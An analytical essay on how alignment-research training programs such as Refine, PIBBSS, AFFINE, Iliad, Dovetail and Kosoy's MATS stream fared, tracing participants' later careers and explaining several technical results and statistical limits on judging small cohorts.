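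Refine went well in other respects. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss unfinished work, and Shimi found some of them exciting. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though other researchers were critical. Some of the five had already been working in alignment when they arrived. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

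Twenty-five posts is about one per person every two weeks during the ten weeks of proposing and criticising ideas. The participants clearly had plenty of ideas, but none had grown into a new agenda by the time Shimi counted, which suggests that developing an idea into an agenda is harder than proposing one. The survey was still almost as favourable as it could be, which is a reason to be cautious about other programs' ratings.

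Shimi blamed the result on how Refine had recruited, chosen and taught its participants. Refine wanted people with "weird and different" ideas, but Conjecture had advertised it on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist.

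Selection should also have been stricter. Shimi now thought that anyone who would work independently straight after the program had to want to start on conceptual alignment at once, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, come up with ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on most of these, but each needed to improve on at least one.

Shimi spent most of the teaching on his own themes and on feedback. He would now begin with structured exercises, a quick overview of the state of the art, and a search for as many flaws as possible in existing models of alignment. The participants did come to understand the problem in detail, but too late. Until then, Shimi had to work out how each idea might be relevant to alignment before he could help improve it.

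Refine began as a way to protect newcomers from the assumptions built into existing approaches, but Shimi came out of it wanting to show them those approaches sooner. This gives some support to the case for apprenticeship, although surveying ten agendas is still very different from spending a year working on one. It suggests that people need to know a fair amount about what others have tried before they can tell whether their own idea is new.

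Shimi had also come to doubt the goal. He thought that training people to find new directions "sidelines the key difficulty" of working out what would solve alignment and leaves it to the next generation. He thought this could be the right choice for someone who expected to have decades or had no plan of their own, but he planned to study why alignment is hard with a small epistemology team at Conjecture. He also considered himself worse at field-building than most people who did it, and MATS was growing and had shown interest in some of Refine's ideas. For these reasons, Conjecture had no plans for a second cohort. The decision was mostly about how Shimi should spend his own time, so it leaves open whether a better version of Refine would have worked.

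### Where the five went

A few weeks is very little time to start an agenda, so the participants' later careers are a better test. Shimi did not identify the individual participants in the breakdown, and guessing would be unreliable.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has the longest public record. *Refine* (Ruby, 2022), an index of posts from the program, lists his post *All the posts I will never write*. He later co-wrote *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) with Adam Shai and others. The paper applies computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study how predictable chaotic systems are, to transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

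The theory concerns processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols predicts best by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. After a symbol x, the belief η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of going from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x. The **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by the bottom line makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

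Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who doesn't know the starting state gives A a probability of 0.5. Seeing a 1 raises this to 0.8, but the process may then switch, so the updated probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second 1 raises it to about 0.84. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and all the beliefs an observer could reach form a pattern that can be very intricate. The paper's experiments found the same pattern in the internal activity of transformers trained only to predict the next symbol.

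Other researchers have built on this. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a researcher Shai mentored, with support from MATS and PIBBSS, found how attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier symbols, carries out a constrained version of the updating rule. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses the theory to derive what an ideal learner would track in a different task. According to the paper, the theory does not predict how a network will handle sequences it never saw in training, so the paper looks to the network's architecture for that.

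Of the work that Refine participants contributed to, this comes closest to a new direction, but it is hard to credit Refine with it. Gietelink Oldenziel was one of several authors, the mathematics was well developed before any of them applied it to transformers, and the paper appeared about a year and a half after the program. The paper also relies heavily on experiments, without which nobody would know whether the theory describes real networks.

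Since then, Gietelink Oldenziel has mostly been an organiser. His posts since June 2024 include announcements of three conferences in the ILIAD series on alignment theory, two agent foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon University and a planned alignment journal. He is now executive director of Iliad, a nonprofit for mainly theoretical alignment research. According to Iliad (2026), the nonprofit started in May 2025 and had about 15 to 20 full-time staff in August 2026.

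Tamsin Leake stayed closer to what Shimi had in mind. Leake's 2026 forum profile lists Leake as co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that works on agent foundations. Orthogonal plans to write a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and separately to design an AI that pursues any goal given to it in this form. Its best candidate for the goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Roughly, QACI starts from an occasion when a real person received a question and later recorded an answer. The AI's aims depend on what that person would have answered if the question had been different, and those hypothetical answers could come from long and careful thought.

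Leake and Persson wrote the scheme out as mathematics in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. It still has serious problems. To find the person in the world, the AI needs a prior, which is an initial weighting of possible worlds. Leake regards "malignancy in the prior" as a crux for this part of alignment, because some heavily weighted worlds may contain agents who are trying to mislead whoever reasons about them.

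QACI is a distinct proposal, and Leake chose the problem, but it is more doubtful that the proposal is radically different. In *Orthogonal*, Leake described the organisation as largely sharing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of AI risk, and the idea of specifying a goal mathematically and having a powerful system pursue it would not have surprised anyone there. At least one other person, Julia Persson, has developed the idea, though from inside the same organisation.

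Chin Ze Shen moved to AI governance. In 2022 he wrote posts for Refine, including *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time* and *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Chin Ze Shen*, describes him as a research affiliate there and a founding member of the AI Standards Lab. He works out how advanced AI could cause harm, assesses how well existing standards would prevent it, and turns research into text for standards that support laws such as the EU AI Act. He has clearly kept his interest in safety engineering and uses it in this work, but the work is hardly alignment research in the sense used here.

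Less is clear about the other two. Linda Linsefors was a mentor at AFFINE in spring 2026, so she is still connected to alignment theory, but mentoring is little evidence of research. Paul Bricman's posts during Refine included one on comparing alignment proposals across risk scenarios and another on tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, a problem close to ontology identification, which Wentworth considers central. It is unclear whether Bricman still works on alignment.

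| Participant | Latest known position | Staying in alignment | Staying in theory | Leading a line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gietelink Oldenziel | Executive director of Iliad, 2026 | Yes, mainly as an organiser | Yes, mainly as an organiser | Shared at most |
| Leake | Head of research at Orthogonal, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Arguably, within Orthogonal |
| Linsefors | Mentor at AFFINE, 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
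| Chin | AI governance and standards | No | No | No |
| Bricman | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The two strongest cases of people staying in alignment are also debatable. An executive director may do little research, and a forum profile shows a person's job, not their recent output. Even so, at least two of the five people were still working in alignment theory, broadly understood, more than three years later. That is much better than Shimi's result of zero, but the test was also much easier to pass.

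### PIBBSS and the value of other disciplines

PIBBSS partly tests Shimi's complaint that Refine's applicants were too alike. Its variety comes from its fellows' disciplines, not from training in method. The organisers are betting that people who understand brains, ecosystems or economies will notice things about advanced AI that alignment researchers have missed, provided they also watch for ways in which AI differs from these systems.

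In 2022, 121 people applied for the first fellowship and 20 received places. About five were philosophers, four came from neuroscience or cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems. The rest included biologists, economists and a chemist. Only four had taken part in technical discussions of AI risk before, and six had almost no exposure to the subject. They therefore spent six weeks in a reading group before the twelve-week fellowship, which included two retreats.

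PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 made interesting progress on promising research programs. It also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of them, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment. Some changed their research or their career, and the summer led to three to five long-term collaborations. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

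These are the organisers' own estimates, and outsiders could hardly check them because few fellows had published anything by the end. When a reader asked why the retrospective did not link to the progress it praised, a reply explained that some fellows were continuing their projects, some had submitted papers to journals or conferences, and some had worked mainly to inform their mentor's research. Academics also preferred to wait for a finished paper rather than post partial results. Refine's participants had written far more in public, so counting posts would make Refine look like a much better program, but the number of posts is a poor measure of whether anyone has found a promising direction.

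Roughly half of the nine projects on the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems, including agent foundations, gained momentum. Philosophers and complexity scientists already ask similar questions in their own fields, so they could use concepts they knew. The five projects that tried to apply ideas from other sciences to the theory of present-day machine learning had less consistent results. For instance, a biologist who wants to treat the training of a neural network as a kind of evolution first needs a detailed account of how the two correspond, and the existing accounts are too crude. The successful projects in this group mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

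An unusual background therefore seems to help most when it overlaps with the problem. Recruiting a linguist or a sociologist might have made Refine's ideas more varied, but they would have needed more time to produce useful ideas. PIBBSS had trouble attracting people from law, political theory and similar fields, so its results provide little evidence of how such people would have done.

A funder who gave the program $25,000 accepts that much of its research will produce nothing useful. *Why I funded PIBBSS* describes the work as mainly "blue sky" research, some of it unlikely to succeed, that might be critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than expected. A funder with this view would not be put off by a summer in which most fellows found nothing new, but would want at least an occasional large success, and a fellowship's first retrospective comes too early to show one.

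By 2024, PIBBSS was moving towards more concrete research directions. Its twelve fellows that summer were more senior on average than the previous year's. They also worked more with existing AI systems and finished more publishable work. Matthew A. Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied a tool that breaks a neural network's activity into separate features, and found that the features do not appear independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, derived further terms in a formula from Watanabe's theory of statistical learning. Magdalena Wache worked out the mathematics of a model of how causes relate across levels of abstraction.

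Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave at least 7 out of 10, and one called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That is respectable, but the work contributes to an existing field. Clarke and Liokumovich did well by bringing skills from elsewhere to problems that alignment researchers had already defined. The organisers seem to have noticed the drawback, since they wanted a better balance of research directions in 2025 and said such diversity was usually the program's strength.

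The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), though the fellowship keeps the old name. It held a cohort in London in summer 2026, before the one in Cape Town. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in mathematics for AI safety with the Fields Institute in Toronto. These give a theorist far more time to develop an idea than a summer does, though PrincInt named the subjects in advance, including the geometry of how networks learn. Fellows from 2025 and 2026 cannot reach the two-year mark before the second half of 2027.

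### A month at AFFINE

Mateusz Bagiński, one of the 2024 fellows, did not fit the new pattern. He spent the fellowship on a conceptual study of what drives minds that achieve goals. AFFINE's funding application names him as the seminar's creator, and he held the first one about a year and a half after his fellowship ended. The rest of the core team, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer, come from Orthogonal, the organisation Leake co-founded after Refine.

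About a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effects on their productivity and state of mind at 8 and 8.1. On average they were still in contact with 7.3 others from the seminar.

The organisers are pleased with these figures but put little weight on them. They admit that they cannot measure what mattered most to them, which was how freely participants learned to think. Nobody can know the seminar's long-term effects after a month, so the two lowest ratings are predictions. The contacts may matter more, because people who work on unfashionable questions need someone to discuss them with, but staying in touch for a month is a modest start. There is also no work from the seminar to judge, since AFFINE asked participants not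 to produce results. The evidence that could distinguish AFFINE from Refine will have to come from what participants do over the next few years.

AFFINE's three organisers are planning a second seminar for January 2027 and would like to add a longer fellowship. They also intend to study Wentworth's training at MATS. They asked for a small budget to cover the event and pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepare.

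### Founding an organisation is easier than founding an agenda

Most people from these programs who stayed in the field and took the lead have founded organisations. Gietelink Oldenziel runs Iliad, Leake co-founded Orthogonal, and Bagiński created AFFINE. Of these, only Orthogonal is built around a founder's own research proposal. This is partly because an organiser recruiting a cohort can see within months whether people apply, while a theorist with a new framework may wait years to learn whether it leads anywhere, usually without colleagues who understand it well enough to help.

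It also strengthens Shimi's doubt about leaving the hard questions to the next generation. If programs for founding new directions mostly produce people who run further programs, someone in a later cohort still has to find the directions. Shimi thought short timelines, meaning little time before very powerful AI arrives, were a reason to stop training others and work on the problem directly. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) instead gives short timelines as the reason for opening three extra fellowship cohorts before the end of the year, since people who join the field sooner have longer to contribute.

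Which of them is right depends on what the field lacks. If many more capable people could make progress on problems that researchers have already stated, a good organiser can contribute more than an additional theorist would. Iliad's introductory course had about 16 participants in April 2026 and 37 in August, and applications per cohort rose tenfold between April and September. If the field mainly lacks a good statement of the problem, as AFFINE's organisers believe, more students will help only to the extent that a few of them become able to supply one.

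Gietelink Oldenziel went through the purest example of method training, but Iliad now does something quite different. Its four-week course, the Iliad Intensive, covers existing theoretical approaches, with material by around 15 people who each wrote about their own speciality. This resembles the tour of the state of the art that Shimi wished Refine had begun with. Some participants go on to a fellowship of about three months, which Iliad's *Announcement* (2026) describes as individual research with a mentor. Iliad ran the first fellowship with PrincInt. It selects people for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, which is closer to Kosoy's standard than to Refine's.

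Iliad also incubates new research organisations, so it still supports new directions. But a newcomer who takes the whole route spends about four months learning what others have tried and working with a mentor before founding an organisation, which is longer than Refine lasted.

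## Do apprentices stay and extend the agenda?

Apprentices are given definitions and open problems, whereas Refine's participants had to invent their own, so one would expect apprentices to finish more work. Some have proved theorems or written explanations that their mentors did not have. It is harder to find apprentices who stayed with a mentor's agenda for years, partly because few groups could afford to keep them.

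### Kosoy's scholars

In October 2023, Kosoy reported that one scholar from her first MATS cohort, in the winter of 2022–23, held a long-term position working on the learning-theoretic agenda. She did not name the scholar. Her report came less than a year after the cohort began, which is too early to show that the scholar stayed in research long term.

LessWrong's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism gives a rough idea of how long newcomers kept publishing. It lists authors and dates, but mostly doesn't show where each author trained. Matolcsi was one of Kosoy's scholars, and Yegreg wrote a first post for a SERI MATS research sprint. The other four people below may have come to the subject in other ways.

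| Author | Posts, without separate proofs | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Matolcsi | 4 | February–April 2023 | Guarantees for learners, criticism, a non-technical introduction |
| Yegreg | 2 | February 2023–February 2024 | Quantum mechanics |
| Viktoria Malyasova | 2 | April 2022–March 2023 | How opinions merge; games in mortal populations |
| hannagabor | 1 | May 2024 | Haggling |
| Marcus Ogren | 1 | April 2025 | Physicalism without the monotonicity principle |
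| Brittany Gelb | 5 | May–December 2025 | An introduction to the theory; Newcomb-like problems |

None of the six has posts more than a year apart. Diffractor, by contrast, helped start the theory in 2020 and was first author of the 2025 paper on regret bounds. According to the paper's announcement, *New Paper*, it also links infra-Bayesianism to Garrabrant induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The algorithm behind the main bound forms beliefs in a similar way and then acts on them.

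A gap in someone's posts does not prove that they left, because the index misses unpublished work. In October 2023, Kosoy thought the most impressive project from the first cohort was one its author had not yet published. Still, the founders appear to have done most of the long-term work on the theory, while newcomers each wrote one or two pieces or several posts within a few months.

Some of those pieces achieved things the founders had not. Matolcsi's result about the monotonicity principle gave Kosoy a stronger objection to her own framework. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* starts with a thought experiment in which someone exploits a Bayesian through a series of bets, then covers ordinary reinforcement learning before generalising each idea to infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor and Kosoy now recommend this introduction over their own. An agenda that depends on recruiting mathematicians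 may gain more from a readable introduction than from another theorem.

### A laboratory with two researchers

A scholar who wanted to keep working with Kosoy would most naturally join the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which she leads. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, lists CORAL's team as Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. She sought money to hire a third researcher for about a year, which would have covered a salary, employment costs and travel to conferences.

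The appeal raised nothing. CORAL was not penniless, though, since it had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from five sources:

- ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their grants to Kosoy personally. Having several funders makes the group less likely to close if one refuses a grant, but this support had not been enough to pay a third salary.

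CORAL still had to find and train someone. Kosoy said the hiring could fail because CORAL might not find a suitable researcher, or might choose one who turned out not to be skilled enough. This suggests that her MATS stream had not produced a supply of people ready to join, although former scholars may have had other jobs or preferred not to move.

Recruiting had been difficult for years. In 2022 alone, Kosoy advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, advertised for a mathematician, and then offered a prize with a fast track to research at ALTER, where she directs AI research. She also planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely in 2023 because of the war.

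Kosoy described interest in the mentorship program she planned for 2025 as "modest" and asked people who had considered applying what had held them back. That interest might still have been enough to fill the few places. One reader had put off deciding until after an online course in learning theory, which had seemed connected with the program. When Kosoy cancelled the program for lack of money, she suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS.

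Vinayak Pathak was the reader who had asked to see the project list before applying. By October 2026, Pathak had co-authored the paper on how much computation robust bandits require and listed CORAL as their only affiliation. CORAL therefore had at least two researchers then, or three if Appel was still there.

Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of computing time that Kosoy's thesis had left open. They also noted that no learner can improve much on the √T growth in regret, because their problem includes an ordinary bandit problem as a special case, and mathematicians had already proved the limit for that case. Pathak is therefore the clearest example of a newcomer who joined Kosoy and extended the central theory. It is less clear that an apprenticeship made this possible, because Kosoy's program did not run that year and Pathak may have arrived with most of the necessary skills.

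In 2026, Kosoy also offered a route into CORAL through PIBBSS. She told applicants that exceptional fellows might receive an additional paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if there was money for it. This would let her work with someone for a summer before paying to employ them.

### Infra-Bayesianism outside CORAL

The agenda has also reached people who worked under a different mentor. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago mentored the fourteen joint first authors. SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, and the organisation Kairos supported the work.

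Most earlier work on the theory consisted of definitions and proofs. To turn the theory into a program, the team had to decide what the agent should store. An ordinary Bayesian agent discards possibilities that the evidence rules out, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of how much reward its plan would have produced in them. Without this record, it could make a sensible plan and then abandon it halfway through.

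Suppose a light will turn red or green. Model A gives red a probability of 0.5, and model B gives it 0.9. The agent has no basis for weighting the models, and its plan earns 10 if the light is green. If the light is red, it must choose between two options:

| Option after red | Reward under A | Reward under B | Value of whole plan under A | Value of whole plan under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 |
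| Second | 2 | 8 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 |

After red, each option on its own has a worst case of 2, so an agent that forgot about green would have no reason to prefer either. Before seeing the light, the agent would have preferred the second option, because it raises the whole plan's worst case from 2.8 to 6. The infra-Bayesian update stores the contribution from green, which is 5 under A and 1 under B, so the agent still prefers the second option after seeing red.

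The agent's beliefs can in principle be an infinite set of such models, but only the corners of the set can determine the worst case, so Aryal and colleagues' program stores a finite list of corners and updates each one. With a single model and no unweighted uncertainty, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, which is a useful check that the program is correct.

The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. It also took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, which earns the most. These were small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, far simpler than the situations that worry alignment researchers. But Kosoy had proved theorems about such agents for years without anyone building one.

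Aryal and colleagues cite Gelb's posts for part of their explanation of why Bayesian learners fail when the truth is not among their hypotheses. People can evidently extend this agenda using written introductions and a mentor other than its founder. This weakens the case for learning from Kosoy personally but supports her claim that the agenda has plenty of work for newcomers. It is not yet known whether any of the fourteen will continue, and none can reach the two-year mark before 2028.

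### Wentworth's agenda without a school

David Lorell is Wentworth's best-known long-term collaborator on natural abstractions. Together they have written *Natural Latents* and posed open problems. But a shared paper does not show that the MATS workshops led to the collaboration, and it is unclear how many of the people Wentworth trained in 2022 stayed in theory. Because he mostly taught general skills, the training could count as a success even if few of them joined his agenda.

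The agenda has attracted people through its published problems. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* offered fellows a problem that Wentworth and Lorell had posed about deterministic natural latents, which are determined exactly by the data. The problem is roughly whether a natural latent that contains some randomness can always be replaced by a deterministic one. The advertisement suggested starting from a comment by Alfred Harwood, one of Dovetail's first fellows. In the following cohort, Robert Adragna studied what the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes about the world and how one might test it.

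Someone at Dovetail can therefore add to Wentworth's agenda without having studied under him. This fits his view that teaching should not take too much of his time. It also means counting only his former trainees would underestimate how far the agenda has spread.

### Dovetail's first four fellows

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, had been a MATS scholar and a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Altair first led others in a project at AI Safety Camp, a program for volunteer research teams. The participants spent most of the three months getting up to speed, so on the next attempt Altair offered wages and the chance to stay longer.

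*Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* says that fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, who joined someone from the earlier camp project. The applicants fell fairly clearly into those who already cared about agent foundations and those who seemed to apply for anything connected with AI. Altair rejected some because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for Altair to help.

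According to Dovetail's *Contributors*, the four fellows were:

- Alfred Harwood, who had a PhD in physics from University College London
- José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo
- Dalcy Ku, an undergraduate at Harvard
- Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London

The Long-Term Future Fund had granted $60,000. By mid-February 2025, about $24,000 of this had gone on wages, for nearly 1,000 hours at $25 an hour. About $3,840 more went on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and recorded talks. The fellows had worked fewer hours than Altair had budgeted for, which left more money for a four-month extension.

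Split equally, a thousand hours would be about six 40-hour weeks per fellow. Altair thinks newcomers need roughly that long to get up to speed, so the first fellowship ended about when research could begin.

The fellows wrote four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results, and two posts setting out ideas nobody had yet formalized. Ku also wrote three shorter notes. Altair encouraged the explanations because writing one shows people exactly what they don't understand, but accepted that this took time from new research. The fellows wrote no academic papers because, in Altair's view, they had no results big enough for one.

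Altair mostly blamed the slow pace of the field but also accepted some of the blame. Other researchers had produced comparable results in three months. Altair had done research for three years without a result and could not keep up with the fellows' four separate projects. The fellows helped one another by reading papers and textbooks together, and Altair invited outside researchers to the group's online chat. But the weekly meetings were too short for everyone to follow everyone else's work, and Altair wished the fellows had started presenting their projects to each other within a few weeks.

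Altair came away slightly more inclined to lead other researchers than to do the research alone. Altair had no results, but a group leader can still be useful by choosing good problems, finding people and giving them someone to talk to, an idea the next cohort tested.

Harwood became interested in agent foundations through AI Safety Camp in January 2024. By 2025 he was leading the group with Altair, and Dovetail's 2026 advertisement still named him as a leader, so he had stayed in theory for more than two years after the camp. He also now chooses problems and supervises other people, which brings him close to meeting the strictest test, leading a line of work. No comparable case is visible among Kosoy's former scholars.

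### A theorem from the second cohort

Dovetail won a grant from ARIA in 2025 and advertised for four to six people at the equivalent of £36,000 a year. It no longer excluded mathematicians more skilled than its leaders, and offered to discuss how the arrangement could work for both sides. At least seven fellows took part that winter. Their projects still varied, but several concerned world models (an agent's internal picture of its surroundings). *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists the fellows' talks on their work, which were open to anyone and ran from 31 January to 17 February 2026.

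Santiago Cifuentes worked on the theorem by Richens and colleagues about reconstructing an environment from an agent's policy. The theorem's proof relies on making the agent reveal what it expects.

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.7, and an outsider wants to work out this number by watching the robot. The outsider gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

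- It presses a red button and then pushes the door 100 times, and the door opens at most k times.
- It presses a blue button and then pushes the door 100 times, and the door opens more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. If k is 50, it will press blue, and if k is 90, it will press red. The outsider tries different values of k and finds that the robot switches at around 70, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The outsider can learn the whole environment by asking similar questions about every other action in every situation.

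The original proof assumed that the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that sometimes picking a button at random does not let the robot hide what it knows or do well without knowing it.

Let δ measure how far the agent can fall short, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is less than one half, the agent must favour the correct button whenever the more likely outcome has a probability above

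1 / (2(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 0.56. The robot may favour the wrong button only when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which happens only when k is close to 70. In the door example, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth for 100 pushes, and within about 0.006 for 10,000. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for an agent that never randomises.

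Cifuentes also reduced what the agent has to be good at. The original theorem assumed competence at every goal of a given length, including goals that combine huge numbers of alternatives. "At most 70 openings", for example, allows an enormous number of different sequences of openings and failures. The new version requires competence only at goals with two alternatives each. For goals of length n, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original 1/√n. A further extension covers environments the agent can only partly observe.

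This was close to the follow-up that Dovetail had suggested in its list of possible projects. Altair and Harwood had recognised which published theorem was worth extending. Cifuentes joined as a fellow in November 2025, extended the theorem, and finished the paper by 4 February 2026. Having a finished proof to improve must have helped, as Kosoy's open problems help her scholars.

Winter Cross, another fellow from that winter, worked on a question closer to Dovetail's own agenda. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* addresses the agent structure problem, the conjecture that anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. Cross studied policies that run on a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, whose next state depends only on its present state and the latest input. Cross aimed to infer something definite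 about the machine's internal structure just from its good performance in many conditions. The proof covers only a simplified setting, but it makes a vague intuition precise enough for others to extend.

Cross has since stayed with Dovetail and written about when unlimited optimisation would be catastrophic. This work directly extends the group's agenda, because Dovetail's *Our research agenda* includes making arguments about existential risk more formal. Cross warns that one of the results in this work doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because that would depend on which imperfect goals training tends to produce.

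Dovetail's second cohort is the best evidence that apprentices can reach results their founder had not reached. Altair had described three years of research without such a result, and a fellow then proved a publishable theorem in about three months. Someone else might have extended the theorem of Richens and colleagues anyway, but the second cohort did so within months of Dovetail listing it. Kosoy, by contrast, already produces theorems herself, so her apprentices add most when they explain the theory, test its weaknesses or take on an open question she has not had time for.

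### When a grant ends

The conditions of the ARIA money limited who could train and for how long. In its next advertisement, Dovetail (2026) raised pay to £30 an hour but accepted only people living in Britain. Fellows had to start by 1 June and finish by mid-August. The 2025 advertisement had offered some fellows a full year, but in 2026 any extension depended on further funding.

A fellow who started at the last moment and took the usual six weeks to get up to speed would have had about four weeks left for research. Altair and Harwood made the short schedule easier by publishing one-page descriptions of problems, including some on world models, which had become a recurring theme in the group's research. Fellows could still propose their own projects, but shorter funding gave them more reason to choose one from the list. Short funding can therefore make a program a stricter apprenticeship,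 even when its leaders would like to give fellows more freedom.

Altair wanted to employ people full time for at least a year. Before the first grant arrived, Altair had paid one future fellow out of pocket. A founder can fund one person that way for a while, but hardly a whole cohort.

CORAL and Dovetail have both relied on ARIA for funding, so they could lose money in the same year. If that happened, their apprentices could not easily switch groups, because the two agendas use different mathematics. A former Dovetail fellow could probably find related work in dynamical systems or information theory, and Kosoy's scholars could use their learning theory elsewhere. Many would then leave their agenda, and its founder would have to spend another three months training each replacement.

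## Training, selection and money as explanations of who lasts

Besides being taught differently, the trainees in these programs passed different entrance tests, began with different degrees of commitment to alignment, and faced different job markets when their stipends ended. Any of these could explain who is still doing theory years later. There may also be no real difference between the programs in who lasts, because the groups are so small that chance could have produced most of the results so far.

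### What five people can show

Shimi counted no radically new agendas among Refine's five participants, but the cohort was too small for this result to be decisive. If each participant independently had a 5 per cent chance of founding one, the chance that none of them would is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. A 5 per cent success rate would be very good in a field with so few agendas.

The same formula gives the highest success rate that fits the result. By a common convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce a result this poor less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives a p of about 45 per cent. Refine's result therefore rules out only that more than about 45 per cent of participants could found an agenda, which few people would have believed anyway. A more encouraging result is that at least two of the five were still in alignment theory years later, but this count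 is just as uninformative because it fits any true rate from about 5 to 85 per cent.

Comparing two kinds of training takes far more people. Suppose 5 per cent of trainees go on to lead a line of work after method training and 15 per cent do after an apprenticeship. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, a study would need

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

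trainees in each group, where 0.10 is the average of the two rates. That is 28 cohorts of Refine's size. With two groups of five, only an enormous gap would stand out. If three of five apprentices led a line of work and none of Refine's participants did, the split would look impressive, but chance alone would divide three successes that unevenly about one time in six.

Even 140 is optimistic, because the formula treats trainees' outcomes as independent. Members of a cohort share a mentor and a job market, so one bad year can hurt all their prospects at once.

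### MATS's alumni figures

MATS has enough alumni to avoid the problem of small samples, at least on the lenient measure of who stays in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on a survey of alumni from the program's first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 78 per cent were working on alignment or control (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they try to), either in a job or independently.

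Only 46 per cent of MATS alumni replied to the survey, which implies about 157 alumni in total. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share still in it would be 36 per cent, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90 per cent. People who have left are presumably less likely to reply, so the true share is probably below the 78 per cent found among respondents. The survey also ran in early to mid 2024, when the latest cohort had been out for less than a year, so hardly any of its members could have counted as durable researchers. The same survey found that 68 per cent of alumni had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post.

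MATS reports in a later recruiting post that it has had 446 fellows, that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety startups. The post does not define "work directly", and the 80 per cent figure combines recent alumni with those who finished years ago.

An unsigned collection of analyses of selection at MATS (2026) includes a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which ten people from the summer 2023 round answered about two years after taking part. Nine of the ten reported working at an AI safety organisation. But the survey was voluntary, and the table that gives this figure also places eight of the ten at a frontier lab, so its categories must overlap or contain mistakes.

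None of these figures separates theorists from other alumni, so the share of theorists who stayed could be almost anything. If theorists were a tenth of the alumni and all of them had left, the overall rate would still be 80 per cent as long as about 89 per cent of the others had stayed.

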